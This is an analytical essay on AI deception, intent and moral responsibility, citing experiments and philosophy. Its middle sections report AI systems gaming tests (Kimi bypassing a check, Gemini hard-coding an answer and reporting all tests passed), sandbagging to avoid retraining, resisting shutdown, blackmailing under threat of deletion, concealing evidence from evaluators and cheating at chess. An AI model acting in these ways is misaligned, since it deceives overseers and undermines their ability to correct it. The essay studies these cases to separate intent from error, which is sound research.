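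Nothing in the two posts suggests that OpenAI wanted a sycophantic model. Its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and the company withdrew the update within days. Whether the company was reckless or negligent depends partly on how the people who approved the release interpreted the testers' unease. If they recognised it as a sign of the sycophancy they had been discussing, they may have consciously disregarded a risk. If they thought it was only a matter of style, they may have been negligent. The posts alone can't settle this, or whether the lapse was serious enough to meet the Code's definitions.

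### Known, profitable and kept

Sycophancy that nobody asked for could plausibly be called a design choice once the company knows about it, profits from it and keeps it. The law firm Jones Walker goes further in *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues?* (2026), arguing that a system optimised to flatter "is doing exactly what it was designed to do". This is too simple for GPT-4o, because OpenAI rewarded approval, and flattery was one way to get it.

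A company that knows about the by-product and keeps it can meet the Code's second level, knowledge. To meet the level of purpose, it must also keep the by-product partly because misleading people is profitable. We can check this much as we would check a chatbot's intent, by asking what the company would do if the false belief brought in no money.

Suppose the approval chatbot's false promises bring the shop $2,000 a month in extra sales and cost it $800 in complaints, while preventing the promises would cost $500. The shop makes more by leaving the chatbot alone. Without the extra sales, it would save $300 a month by fixing the problem. The shop therefore keeps the chatbot as it is because it profits from customers' false belief, and the case has become engineered manipulation. If the repair cost $1,500 a month instead, the shop would leave the chatbot alone even without the extra sales,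 so it would be misleading customers knowingly but not necessarily on purpose.

The profit has to come from the distortion, not just from the chatbot in general. Jones Walker cites a disclosure by the department store Macy's that users of its shopping chatbot spent 400% more than other shoppers. But those users may already have been planning to buy more, and the figure doesn't show that the chatbot misled anyone.

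Outsiders rarely see a company's calculations, but they can see what it does after it learns of a problem. Gervais and Nay note in *The Phantom Agent* that criminal courts ordinarily infer intent from circumstantial evidence and can convict corporations, which have no minds. A company's repeated refusal to make a cheap repair could be such evidence.

A company might reply that fixing one distortion can cause another. Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking experiment, this could stop the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. Adding safety examples did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the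 model's scores on public tests. A developer who tried either remedy in good faith could have made the problem harder to detect.

A developer who removes user ratings also loses useful information because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Other remedies can reduce accuracy, as happened when Gemini 3 Pro withheld its inconsistent answers. A company may therefore know about a distortion and keep it because every available remedy would make the product worse.

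The strength of this excuse depends on what the repair involves. OpenAI reduced much of the harm from its update by changing the system prompt in one night, then went back to an earlier version. A companion app could return the user's goodbye and lose only the extra time users spent there because of the pressure. The shop in the approval case would face a real trade-off if stopping the false promises made its chatbot worse at answering other questions. If it would lose only the sales to customers who wrongly expected a refund, it would be giving up only the profit from misleading them.

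## What evidence separates intent from mistake?

A company's emails and accounts may show why it kept making a false promise that made it money. A chatbot leaves only its output, which sometimes includes reasoning it wrote before its answer, and a false output can have several causes. Frequent cover-ups don't establish intent, because biasing the coins in Shkolnikov's coin-flipping program would make its apparent cover-ups more frequent without making them deliberate. To find out why a system gave a false answer, researchers have to change its situation and see whether the answer changes as it would if the system were trying to mislead.

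### Four mistaken inferences

Shkolnikov names four mistakes that researchers make when they infer a motive from behaviour. One, which he calls *deferred commitment*, is to trust a model's later account of an earlier choice. If the shop's manager asks the chatbot why it promised the refund, the chatbot writes an explanation based on the conversation so far, including the promise. The explanation may be plausible but unrelated to what produced the promise.

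*Selection misattribution* means assuming a model preferred whatever output it produced. Sampling can produce a false "Yes" even when the model gives the correct "No" a much higher probability.

Even a model that favours a falsehood may not do so because it misleads anyone. Shkolnikov calls overlooking this possibility *utility misattribution*, and proposes comparing errors in both directions to avoid it. A chatbot that wrongly refuses refunds as often as it wrongly promises them probably just handles the policy badly. If it errs only towards promises, and promises close tickets, that benefit may partly explain the errors. But a lopsided pattern isn't enough to show intent, because the approval chatbot would also err mostly towards promises, out of a habit it learned from ratings.

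*Emergence misattribution* means concluding that a model worked out a deceptive strategy for itself when the prompt or the training data may have supplied it.

### A secret choice that never existed

Shkolnikov tested two models with open weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Anyone can download the internal numbers of such models, so he could read the probability of each answer before the software picked one.

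In one experiment, a model was told to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so the model was in the same state each time, and no run could contain a choice that another lacked. When then asked which option it had chosen, the model gave answers spread across all ten. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, the model assigned about 99.9% probability to that answer, so it could report a secret choice when there was one.

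Once a model had named an option, it stuck to that option in about 99% of later continuations, and its explanations fitted the choice. An investigator who questions a chatbot about its motives could get the same confident answer every time and still learn nothing about why it acted.

A further experiment measured how often sampling alone produces falsehoods. Each model read a 20-line equipment log and answered questions such as whether the log recorded more than five warnings. Some common sampling settings discard unlikely words. With the settings Shkolnikov used, the false answer remained possible in 123 of 480 situations for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those situations, about one answer in five was false. If that rate held for each model, sampling would have produced a false answer about 5% of the time for Gemma and 1% for Qwen. A busy customer service operation would see many false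 transcripts at those rates, but repeating the question would usually show that the false answer was in the minority.

### When the listener already knows

Shkolnikov also adapted a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, playing a trader, hid an insider tip from its manager. In his version, the model plays Alpha, an automated trader that has bought shares after receiving a confidential message about a merger. The manager, Amy, asks whether Alpha received non-public information before the announcement. In some runs the prompt states that Amy has already seen the message, and in others that she knows only what Alpha reports.

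If Amy already knows about the tip, denying it can't fool her. A model that denies it out of habit should do so whether or not she knows. But when the answer didn't affect Alpha's profits, the models preferred concealment more when Amy didn't know than when she did, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, so her knowledge affected what they preferred to say.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question:

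| Form of the question | Rise for Gemma | Rise for Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" admits the tip | 59 points | 25 points |
| "No" admits the tip | 8 points | 1 point |

A model responding only to what Amy would learn should show a similar rise in both rows. The difference could arise because Amy's ignorance also made the models more likely to say "No" to any question. That would increase concealment when "No" hides the tip and reduce concealment when "No" admits the tip. A general shift towards "No" of about 25 points for Gemma and 12 for Qwen would fit the figures, leaving concealment effects close to the averages of 33 and 13. Shkolnikov didn't test this explanation. In any case, the evidence is stronger for Gemma, because Qwen's effect almost disappeared under one wording.

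He ran a follow-up to test whether the models were responding to how far the report could change Amy's mind. The result was inconclusive, partly because the models failed to distinguish a manager with partial records from one with no records or complete records. Amy's knowledge mattered, but the experiments don't establish that the models intended to make her believe something false.

Shkolnikov gave Alpha a motive by telling the model that its objective was to maximise quarterly returns, then varied whether concealment would preserve or forfeit the gains from the trade. The objective raised Gemma's concealment by 12 points when concealment preserved the gains and by 3 points when it forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. A model pursuing that objective should have concealed less when concealment lost money. The words "maximise quarterly returns" may simply have prompted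 the models to play a shady trader. This result is tentative, because the models didn't reliably register who would gain or lose from each answer.

### Supplying a motive or a method

In the last experiment, Shkolnikov varied the prompt to find where the deceptive strategy came from. One prompt gave the model only the role of Alpha. A longer one added a motive, which was to protect the gains from the trade, and a reason to hide the tip, because Compliance would reverse the trade if the report named a non-public source. The longest also supplied the tactic by telling Alpha to present the trade as the result of public analysis.

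Adding the tactic to the motive increased the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Shkolnikov also had the models reason before answering, cutting off the reasoning wherever it began to state an answer, and the increases were then about 36 and 29 points. Instructions for deceiving therefore had a large effect beyond that of a reason to deceive.

But the tactic was close to an order, and models generally follow orders, so the gap between motive and tactic mostly shows how much difference the order made. It doesn't show whether a motive produces deception that the role alone would not, which matters more for the concealment case. A larger model might also work out the tactic more readily. Shkolnikov doesn't claim that models can't derive deceptive strategies. He planned this experiment in advance but did not preregister it.

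It remained unclear where the strategy came from. Even when the prompt gave a model only a role, the model could have learned from human writing how traders cover things up.

### What went wrong with ape language

In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists tried to teach apes to sign. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Herb Terrace hoped that Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee he was raising, would interpret for wild chimpanzees. Then Terrace went through the videos and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. Nim's best-known "sentence" was a string of 16 signs that repeated a request for an orange. He may have learned only that more signing brought the food sooner.

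*Lessons from a Chimp*, written by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, finds similar faults in research on *scheming*, an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that people don't want it to have. It criticises the research for relying on anecdotes, leaving out control conditions, lacking a clear theory of what counts as scheming, and describing results in exaggerated language.

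In one much-repeated anecdote, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker hired through the website TaskRabbit would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. A study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, though they could just have been bad moves. *Lessons from a Chimp* does accept that the study caught OpenAI's o3 cheating. The model tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of its games.

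Its example of a missing control comes from shutdown experiments, in which researchers told models to solve as many problems as possible and also to shut themselves down, then treated any wavering as resistance. A model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better may waver in the same way, and nobody would find that sinister. Comparing the two cases would show how much of the wavering comes from contradictory instructions.

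The comparison with apes is more useful as a warning about method than as a prediction. The ape researchers overestimated what their animals could do, but models can clearly write deceptive messages when told to. The dispute is about how often they would do it without being told to. Researchers can also run a model thousands of times and change one line of its prompt, which Terrace couldn't do with Nim.

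*Lessons from a Chimp* also requires a deceiver to know the truth, so testing for deception means first establishing what the model had right.

### Honesty tests and lie detectors

KnownLieBench asks a model a neutral question before the conversation. MASK, a 2025 benchmark by Ren and colleagues, also asks neutral questions, then compares the model's answers with what it states under pressure to answer falsely. This comparison separates honesty from accuracy, which ordinary tests of factual knowledge don't do.

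Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that MASK's use of role-play to pressure models makes it hard to distinguish deception from following instructions. A model that speaks a dishonest character's lines may be doing what the person who wrote the prompt asked.

Careful grading doesn't necessarily separate lies from mistakes, because human and automatic graders can agree on a label and both be wrong. MASK's automatic grader agreed with human graders 86.4% of the time, but Smith and colleagues found systematic flaws in how the benchmark labels answers as lies. A similar benchmark, DeceptionBench, had a claimed 97.1% agreement with humans, but Gupta and colleagues found that in 18% of its scenarios, the prompt lacked the facts needed to determine the truth.

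Some researchers try to detect deception from a model's internal activity instead of its words. They train a *probe*, a small program that looks for patterns in that activity, on examples of honest and deceptive answers. A probe might catch a lie that reads like the truth. Gupta and colleagues tested two existing probes on text that was false or sounded deceptive but fooled nobody, including sarcasm, a game that allowed only wrong answers, a medieval peasant's beliefs, and lies that the model was only translating. The probes often classified these as deception. They seem to have learned, in part, what deceptive situations look like.

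To test a lie detector, researchers need statements they already know are lies. With people, they can ask a volunteer to lie about a card the volunteer is holding. But a model told to lie may only be obeying or playing a role, and if it gives a false answer without being told to lie, researchers can't be sure the answer was a lie.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country, and not to admit it when asked. Because the researchers know which behaviour each model was given, they can check whether an investigator's conclusions are correct. A method that misses these behaviours deserves little trust. Finding them is weaker evidence that a method works, because narrow training may leave unusual traces in a model, and a habit that developed during ordinary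 training might be harder to find.

Gupta and colleagues propose matching each claim to the evidence for it. A log of false promises shows what the shop's chatbot does. Evidence that customers believe the promises and lose money shows the effect. To say why the chatbot does it, the shop needs to change the suspected cause and rule out other explanations. Gupta and colleagues accept that behaviour alone can justify monitoring or an investigation before the shop has done all this. They answer the objection that waiting for strong evidence would be reckless if the danger is catastrophic by saying that people may act on weak evidence as long as they don't present it as strong.

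### Investigating a single incident

Suppose a company catches its coding agent (a model that writes and runs programs) deleting code that monitors it. If the agent was trying to make the program faster, a filter that asks a person to approve deletions should be enough. But if it was trying to escape monitoring, it might find a way around the filter. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by researchers who study such incidents, uses this example to argue for *model forensics*, the investigation of why a model did something harmful.

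The post uses Shah and colleagues' distinction between *mistakes* and *misalignment*, and counts a harmful action as misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent. This test fits the concealment case better than the instruction case, where the chatbot did what the managers wanted.

*Model Incrimination*, a conference paper on the method, describes how investigators first read the model's written reasoning for ideas about what caused the action, then test those ideas by changing the prompt or the surroundings. The reasoning may be inaccurate, so they don't treat it as proof of motive. They also can't check the true motive directly, so they look for several independent experiments that support the same explanation.

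In the concealment case, the false answers by text message might come from an old copy of the policy. To find out, the shop could vary the channel and the customer's access to the policy separately:

| Situation | If the answer depends on what the customer can check | If the text-message service has old data |
|---|---|---|
| Website, policy beside the chat | Correct | Correct |
| Website, chatbot told that the policy is hidden | False | Correct |
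| Text message, policy not visible | False | False |
| Text message, customer mentions having the policy open | Correct | False |

The first and third rows are the shop's existing records and fit both explanations. Only the changes in the other two rows can distinguish between the explanations, and even these may have side effects. For example, a customer's mention of the policy might make the chatbot look it up. Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz, who used this method on several models in 2026, report that they rarely got such a change right the first time and had to reread the model's reasoning to see how it had interpreted the change.

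An investigator may need several results, because there is good reason to doubt an accusation of deceit at first. Suppose the shop starts with odds of 49 to 1 that the false promises have an innocent cause. The promises themselves don't change those odds if they are equally likely under both explanations. If the result in the second row of the table is then "false", that result has a 90% chance if the chatbot exploits what customers can't see and a 5% chance otherwise. Because it is 18 times as likely if the chatbot does this, it raises the probability of exploitation from 2% to about 27%. A second, equally strong result would raise the probability to about 87%, but only if the two tests were independent. If the same faulty web page affected both, the second would add very little.

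### Laziness in Kimi K2

The method's most detailed example involves Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model had to give a code library an automatic check for a common kind of programming error, then save its changes to the project. The library already contained many of these errors, so the new check blocked the save. Kimi could either fix them all or bypass the check, which the prompt didn't allow. It bypassed the check in 13% of the runs.

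Kimi often remarked in its reasoning on how much work the fixes would be. To test whether effort was the cause, the investigators reduced the number of errors. The rate of workarounds fell smoothly, as it should if Kimi was avoiding work. If Kimi had instead misunderstood the task and thought that it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have given that advice when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. The investigators concluded that the shortcut was intentional.

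They then asked whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove. A model that knew might try to hide what it had done, so they let Kimi choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would find it. Kimi didn't choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after doing the job properly.

The investigators describe this as real laziness without substantial evidence of misalignment. They admit that the lack of a cover-up is weak evidence, since Kimi may have suspected a test, not understood the review options, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it. Kimi also claimed in its reasoning that its approach was better than the one the user requested, so it may have persuaded itself that the shortcut was acceptable.

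Singh and Kroiz found something similar when Kimi K2 Thinking had to identify a secret number from hints that were wrong 30% of the time. Kimi had also come across the location of the file containing the answer. It cheated by reading the file in 76.8% of runs, but in only 8.1% when the hints were always right. When asked after cheating whether reading the file was legitimate, it usually said yes, but it never did when asked about the same behaviour in the third person. People make similar excuses for themselves, and it is hard to say exactly what they knew at the time, too.

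A model can also break a rule knowingly without hiding it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes coding tasks in which one test contradicted the specification. Kimi K3 cheated to pass the test in 83 of 120 attempts, but in 70 of those it explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test. These explanations are evidence that it knew it was breaking the specification and wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

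### Explanations that turned out to be innocent

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more benign explanation. In one, models working on mathematics problems disabled their shutdown mechanism, even when told to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that the models were confused about whether the problems or the shutdown instruction took priority. The behaviour stopped when the prompt made clear that the shutdown instruction did.

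Singh and Kroiz reached a similar conclusion about *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming. They gave models an arithmetic test after telling them that a score above 50% would lead to retraining instead of deployment. DeepSeek R1 underperformed in 60.5% of runs, apparently to protect itself, but its reasoning showed it trying to work out whether the user wanted a low score. Edits that clarified the user's wishes cut its rate to 4.2% and o3's from 31.6% to zero.

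In an experiment by Hopman and colleagues, when faced with deletion, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed a person in 86% of runs. The prompt had told it to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that instruction, the rate fell to 18%.

This is a weaker defence than the one in the shutdown case. The instruction evidently caused much of the blackmail, so the 86% is weak evidence of how often the model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. But the blackmail could still have been intentional, just as an employee who lies only after the boss brings up sales targets is still lying. The remaining 18% also needs an explanation. Macar and colleagues found that the model's sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate, so self-preservation may not have been the motive.

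Changing one feature at a time can also hide a cause. Singh and Kroiz studied an email in which Kimi K2.5 sometimes warned investors that a company was helping to monitor a persecuted minority in Myanmar. Moving the company's client to Sweden only lowered the rate of warnings from 65% to 59%. After they removed most of the other reasons for a warning, the same move lowered it from 19% to 3%. An investigator who tried only the first change would probably have concluded that the country didn't matter.

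### When confusion is not enough

Some cases survive this kind of scrutiny. Singh and Kroiz had DeepSeek R1 take an evaluation and report anything suspicious about it. R1 found a note, supposedly from an earlier copy of itself, in which the copy admitted making the questions too easy so that nobody would use the models in autonomous weapons. R1 answered that it had seen nothing suspicious in 46.9% of runs. When the stated motive was fun instead, R1 concealed the note in only one of 86 runs, so it did understand that the question covered the note.

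The concealment rate fell to 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead of an earlier copy of R1. In its reasoning, R1 often argued that it should be consistent with its earlier self, and when the researchers repeatedly replaced sentences about the earlier copy, concealment fell to 33%. The note's closing line, which expressed hope that the reader would understand, also encouraged concealment. R1 was therefore concealing something it had read and understood, though for a reason few people would have guessed.

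Gemini 3.6 Flash's behavior is harder to excuse than Kimi K3's. In the coding tasks with a test that contradicted the specification, it cheated in all 120 attempts and never explained the conflict. On one task, it added a line that returned the expected answer for that exact test, kept a correct method for everything else, and reported that all tests had passed. The report was true but would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the program met the specification. The added line shows that Gemini treated the test differently from other inputs, but finding out whether it left out the conflict to mislead the team would require another experiment, such as one in which the team already knew about the conflict.

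In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that several leading models sometimes took covert actions, such as breaking a rule in secret or withholding information. This is evidence that covert behaviour isn't confined to one company's models. But the tests used situations designed to elicit this behaviour, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

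In case studies from summer 2026, Anthropic tried to reduce that problem by choosing transcripts in which the model didn't mention being tested. The company accepts that this is far from enough to rule out the model recognizing a test in subtler ways. It also asks whether a model that helped with something harmful failed to see the harm, or saw it and carried on.

An AI system that continues a harmful action doesn't necessarily intend the harm. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes Anthropic's investigation of Claude Mythos Preview, which took aggressive steps to finish tasks in ways the user wouldn't have endorsed. Anthropic traced this behavior to a drive to complete the user's goals that outweighed concern about the risk. In a person, this would be closer to recklessness than to malice or an honest mistake.

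The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has counted 698 incidents reported by users. Because these incidents didn't arise in scenarios invented by researchers, they are useful evidence that troubling behaviour occurs in ordinary use. However, the reports describe what systems did, not why. The count could include sampling errors, misunderstood instructions and deliberate concealment, and more reports wouldn't separate them. Better records may not settle questions of intent either. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, people disagreed about the agents' motive. Shkolnikov argues that the prompt and the software running the agents supplied the objective.

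Investigators can study a motive after the fact only if they can rerun the incident. They need at least the full message history and a copy of the files as they were at the time. If the system used live websites or other outside services, they may have to simulate those too.

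## Who can be blamed if nobody intended to mislead?

Suppose investigators rerun the shop's conversations, read its emails and find that neither the chatbot nor anyone at the shop wanted the customer to believe something false. She has still lost the price of the headphones and may want to know who is at fault. Courts have their own tests for that. Moral blame also has conditions, and some philosophers think that when a system learns, there may be nobody who meets them.

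### Control and knowledge

We usually blame people for a harm only if they had some control over it and knew, or could have known, what they were doing. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, holds that a person is responsible only if she knows the facts surrounding her action, can decide freely and has alternatives. A shop assistant who promises a refund because his manager gave him last year's policy does not know the relevant facts.

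With machines, responsibility usually follows control. Everyone knows what a candle does, so an owner who burns down his house with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because explosions are no part of how a candle normally works and the owner couldn't have planned for one. Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement:

1. Nobody is justly responsible for what a machine does without enough control over it, and control requires being able to predict its behaviour.
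2. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, partly by trial and error, so it will make some mistakes.
3. The manufacturer therefore can't predict what the machine will do in a particular situation, and neither can the operator.
4. For a growing class of machine actions, then, nobody is justly responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it couldn't have predicted this wait. Matthias thinks that society can't realistically give up such machines, so it has to face a *responsibility gap*.

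His argument applies better to the lift than to the shop's chatbot. A chatbot like the shop's usually stops learning before customers use it, so the developer can test the same model that customers will use. The approval case is closer to the lift if the shop keeps retraining its chatbot on new ratings.

The step from 3 to 4 is also doubtful, because it requires knowledge of the particular error. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because a good average doesn't rule out mistakes. But we blame people for taking risks without requiring them to know that much. A driver who speeds past a school can't predict whether he will hit a child, or which one. A shop that knows its chatbot gets some refund questions wrong is in a similar position, even if it can't tell which customer will get the next false promise. Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling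 such lifts without proper warning of the dangers, and calls this a different point, but in the case of the customer with the headphones it is close to the main one.

### Four gaps

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of four gaps, and that learning isn't the only cause. Long before AI, large organisations had a *problem of many hands*, in which nobody seems to be at fault for an outcome because so many people contributed to it.

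Matthias's gap is the *culpability gap*, in which everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. In the approval case, one team might have added the thumbs-up button, another trained the model on the clicks, and a third written the tests. Perhaps none of them could reasonably have foreseen the false promises. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who expect to escape blame will take less care, and that victims will be less likely to receive compensation.

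A *moral accountability gap* opens when people can't explain their part in what happened. The customer asks an employee at the shop why the chatbot promised her a refund, and he doesn't know. The engineers may not know either, and the developer may keep what it does know secret for commercial reasons. She may want an explanation without wanting to blame anyone. People ask each other for reasons all the time, and the answers help them trust each other and think about the effects of what they do.

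The *public accountability gap* arises when a public body can't give citizens an explanation it owes them. Suppose a city council's chatbot wrongly tells a resident that she can get her money back for an unused parking permit. If the council bought the chatbot from a private firm that won't disclose how it works, the council can't explain the error to her. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who couldn't or wouldn't explain the failures of the systems some US states used to allocate welfare benefits.

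The *active responsibility gap* arises before any harm occurs. A product manager at the shop may sincerely believe that her job is to satisfy customers and that checking the chatbot's promises is someone else's job. Or an engineer may know he should check them but lack the training to do so, or give in to pressure to launch.

Unlike the others, this last gap can remove an excuse. If the product manager should have realised that the promises were her concern, she can be blamed for not realising it. The engineer is more to blame, since he knew what he ought to do. A company full of such people has an active responsibility gap, but many of its staff are still culpable.

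### Fault without intent

In ordinary life, blame doesn't require intent. We blame a parent who leaves medicine where a toddler can reach it, and we blame him more if someone had warned him. The same standards of negligence and recklessness apply to chatbots. In the approval case, the shop could have realized with a little thought that early ratings might reward false good news.

Several philosophers conclude that there is no responsibility gap. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the assumption that technology creates one. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that when an autonomous machine does harm, either no one is to blame or its designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They think the real problem is that people may build machines with morally unacceptable risks.

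Negligence is harder to justify as a ground for blame than recklessness. Some philosophers doubt that people are blameworthy for what never crossed their minds. They would look for an earlier choice that someone can be blamed for, such as a decision to skip the developer's guidance on testing. Someone in a company that buys a chatbot will often have made such a choice. But if the company's managers had no reason to suspect that anything was missing, these philosophers may find nobody to blame.

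It is also hard to say how much care is enough. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI to bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They accept that nobody is culpable in such cases if the risk of failure was as low as technology allowed and the risk to each person was as small as possible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming the answer, because disputes about responsibility for AI are disputes about what reasonable care would be.

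Their reply is strong for systems that do something new. It is weaker for the refund cases, because giving the chatbot the current policy and testing it on twenty common questions is an obvious precaution for any shop. The standard is less clear for the developer, which has to decide how much testing would reveal behavior that appears only with certain customers.

### The organisation as culprit

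Sometimes every employee does a reasonable job and the company still misleads its customers. In the stale-data case, suppose the legal team updated the policy page, the engineers kept the chatbot running and the marketing team gave it a friendly tone, but nobody was assigned to pass new policies to the chatbot. Blaming any one employee seems unfair, but the shop could have given someone that task.

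The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can be responsible in its own right if it can form judgements, weigh reasons and control what it does. A company with managers, meetings and a way to change its own procedures seems to qualify. It can also respond to blame by apologising, paying compensation and changing how it works, none of which its software can do on its own behalf.

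One can blame both a company and a careless executive. Critics can object that companies have "no soul to blame and no body to kick", a phrase Santoni de Sio and Mecacci quote. On their view, companies help create culpability gaps, and blaming a company may let a careless executive in it escape blame. But finding that a company was badly organised leads naturally to asking who organised it.

Group responsibility applies less well when the fault arises between organisations. The developer and the shop may each have sensible procedures but no shared one, and they aren't a group that could have made decisions together. Each can still be at fault for its own part, including for never asking what the other had assumed.

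### Accidents, answers and compensation

Some false promises will still be nobody's fault. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars, with a 20-minute radio delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. Taxes and insurance often spread such costs on Earth.

Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but denies that these gaps have to be a problem. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that this position makes no sense, because calling something a responsibility gap already implies that people should care about it. Champagne may be right about what the term implies, but that doesn't settle how much people should care. The lack of a culprit seems a small loss if a shop pays a customer its chatbot misled and corrects the chatbot, but money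 does much less to make up for a death caused by a chatbot's false medical advice.

Compensation doesn't require blame. A guest who has a sudden dizzy spell and knocks over a vase did nothing wrong, but she would normally offer to pay. The shop has an additional reason to pay, since it chose to use a chatbot and saved money by doing so. Paying for every false promise would also give it a reason to prevent them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that this incentive is one of the things lost when nobody can be blamed.

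The customer may want more than money. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI leaves too many people responsible, and that the real difficulty is dealing with them all. He uses "responsibility" to mean *answerability*, the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to the person it harmed. On his account, someone who caused or contributed to a harm is answerable for it if they had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault.

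Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. He drove carefully, so he deserves no blame, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and said that it had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason we fail to satisfy becomes a reason to do the next best thing. If a parent had a reason to take the children to the beach today but can't, that becomes a reason to take them tomorrow.

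Kiener admits that his argument isn't conclusive, and other philosophers deny that the driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect his judgement. Even if Kiener is right, he hasn't refuted Matthias, whose argument was largely about blame. But he does show that people can still owe an answer when nobody can be blamed. If an agreeable model and a missing policy together produced the false promise, the developer and the shop each owe the customer an answer about the whole promise, and neither can avoid this by pointing to the other. A short answer may be enough. The shop can explain what it checked and why it trusted the chatbot without knowing how the model computed its reply.

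### If the system did intend it

Suppose investigators instead find that the chatbot in the concealment case promised refunds because customers who couldn't check would believe it. The chatbot might then seem to take some of the blame from its makers, as an employee does when he lies on his own initiative.

If a salesman invents a refund policy to meet his target, we blame him, and we also blame his manager if she set a target that nobody could meet honestly. In a passage Kiener quotes, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman writes that responsibility is not "cut up, like a pie", with smaller slices when more people join in. The manager may have a partial excuse, because she could rely to some extent on an adult salesman knowing that lying is wrong. Nobody can yet rely on a chatbot in this way, because it can state that lying is wrong and still not act accordingly. Blame also means little to a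 chatbot, which can't pay for the headphones or lose its job. And the developer has shaped the chatbot far more than any employer shapes a salesman.

A dog has aims of its own, but we don't hold it morally responsible. If it bites the postman, we ask what the owner knew and whether she kept it on a lead. The dog's intention to bite doesn't excuse her, and she is more to blame if she knew it liked biting postmen. This seems the right way to treat a chatbot's intentions. The comparison is too lenient on developers, though, because a dog's owner didn't design its appetites, while the developer in the concealment case rewarded the chatbot for closing tickets. It may also be too harsh, because people have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know roughly what to expect from them. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child,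 which few parents would have foreseen.

One could also treat the chatbot as a defective product, like the exploding candle, and ignore its intentions. This directs attention to the manufacturer and suits the stale-data case quite well. But an ordinary defect doesn't depend on who is looking, whereas the concealment chatbot gives staff the right answer. A defective product also fails to do what it was supposed to do, but a chatbot that closes tickets by making false promises is doing what its training rewarded.

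Whether the system intended to mislead therefore affects its makers' blame mainly by changing what they could have known and done. If the chatbot hid its false promises from thorough and sensible tests, the developer has some excuse. But if the developer knew that models trained on similar rewards had learned to mislead people, and tested this one only with the returns policy in front of it, the chatbot's intention makes the developer more blameworthy.

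### "The model decided" and "only an artefact of training"

A company that wants to avoid blame for a refund its chatbot promised can describe the chatbot in two opposite ways. It can say that the model decided to make the promise, or that the promise was a meaningless statistical side effect of training.

The first excuse treats the chatbot as if it were the last person to handle the decision. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, warns that humanising AI systems makes it easier for their creators to dodge responsibility. Somebody at the shop chose to let a chatbot answer questions about refunds without having a person confirm its promises, and then chose whether to honour them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe something similar in government offices, where officials who used to judge individual cases have lost discretion to the specialists who program the software and analyse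 the data. People still exercise that discretion, but citizens have more trouble finding them.

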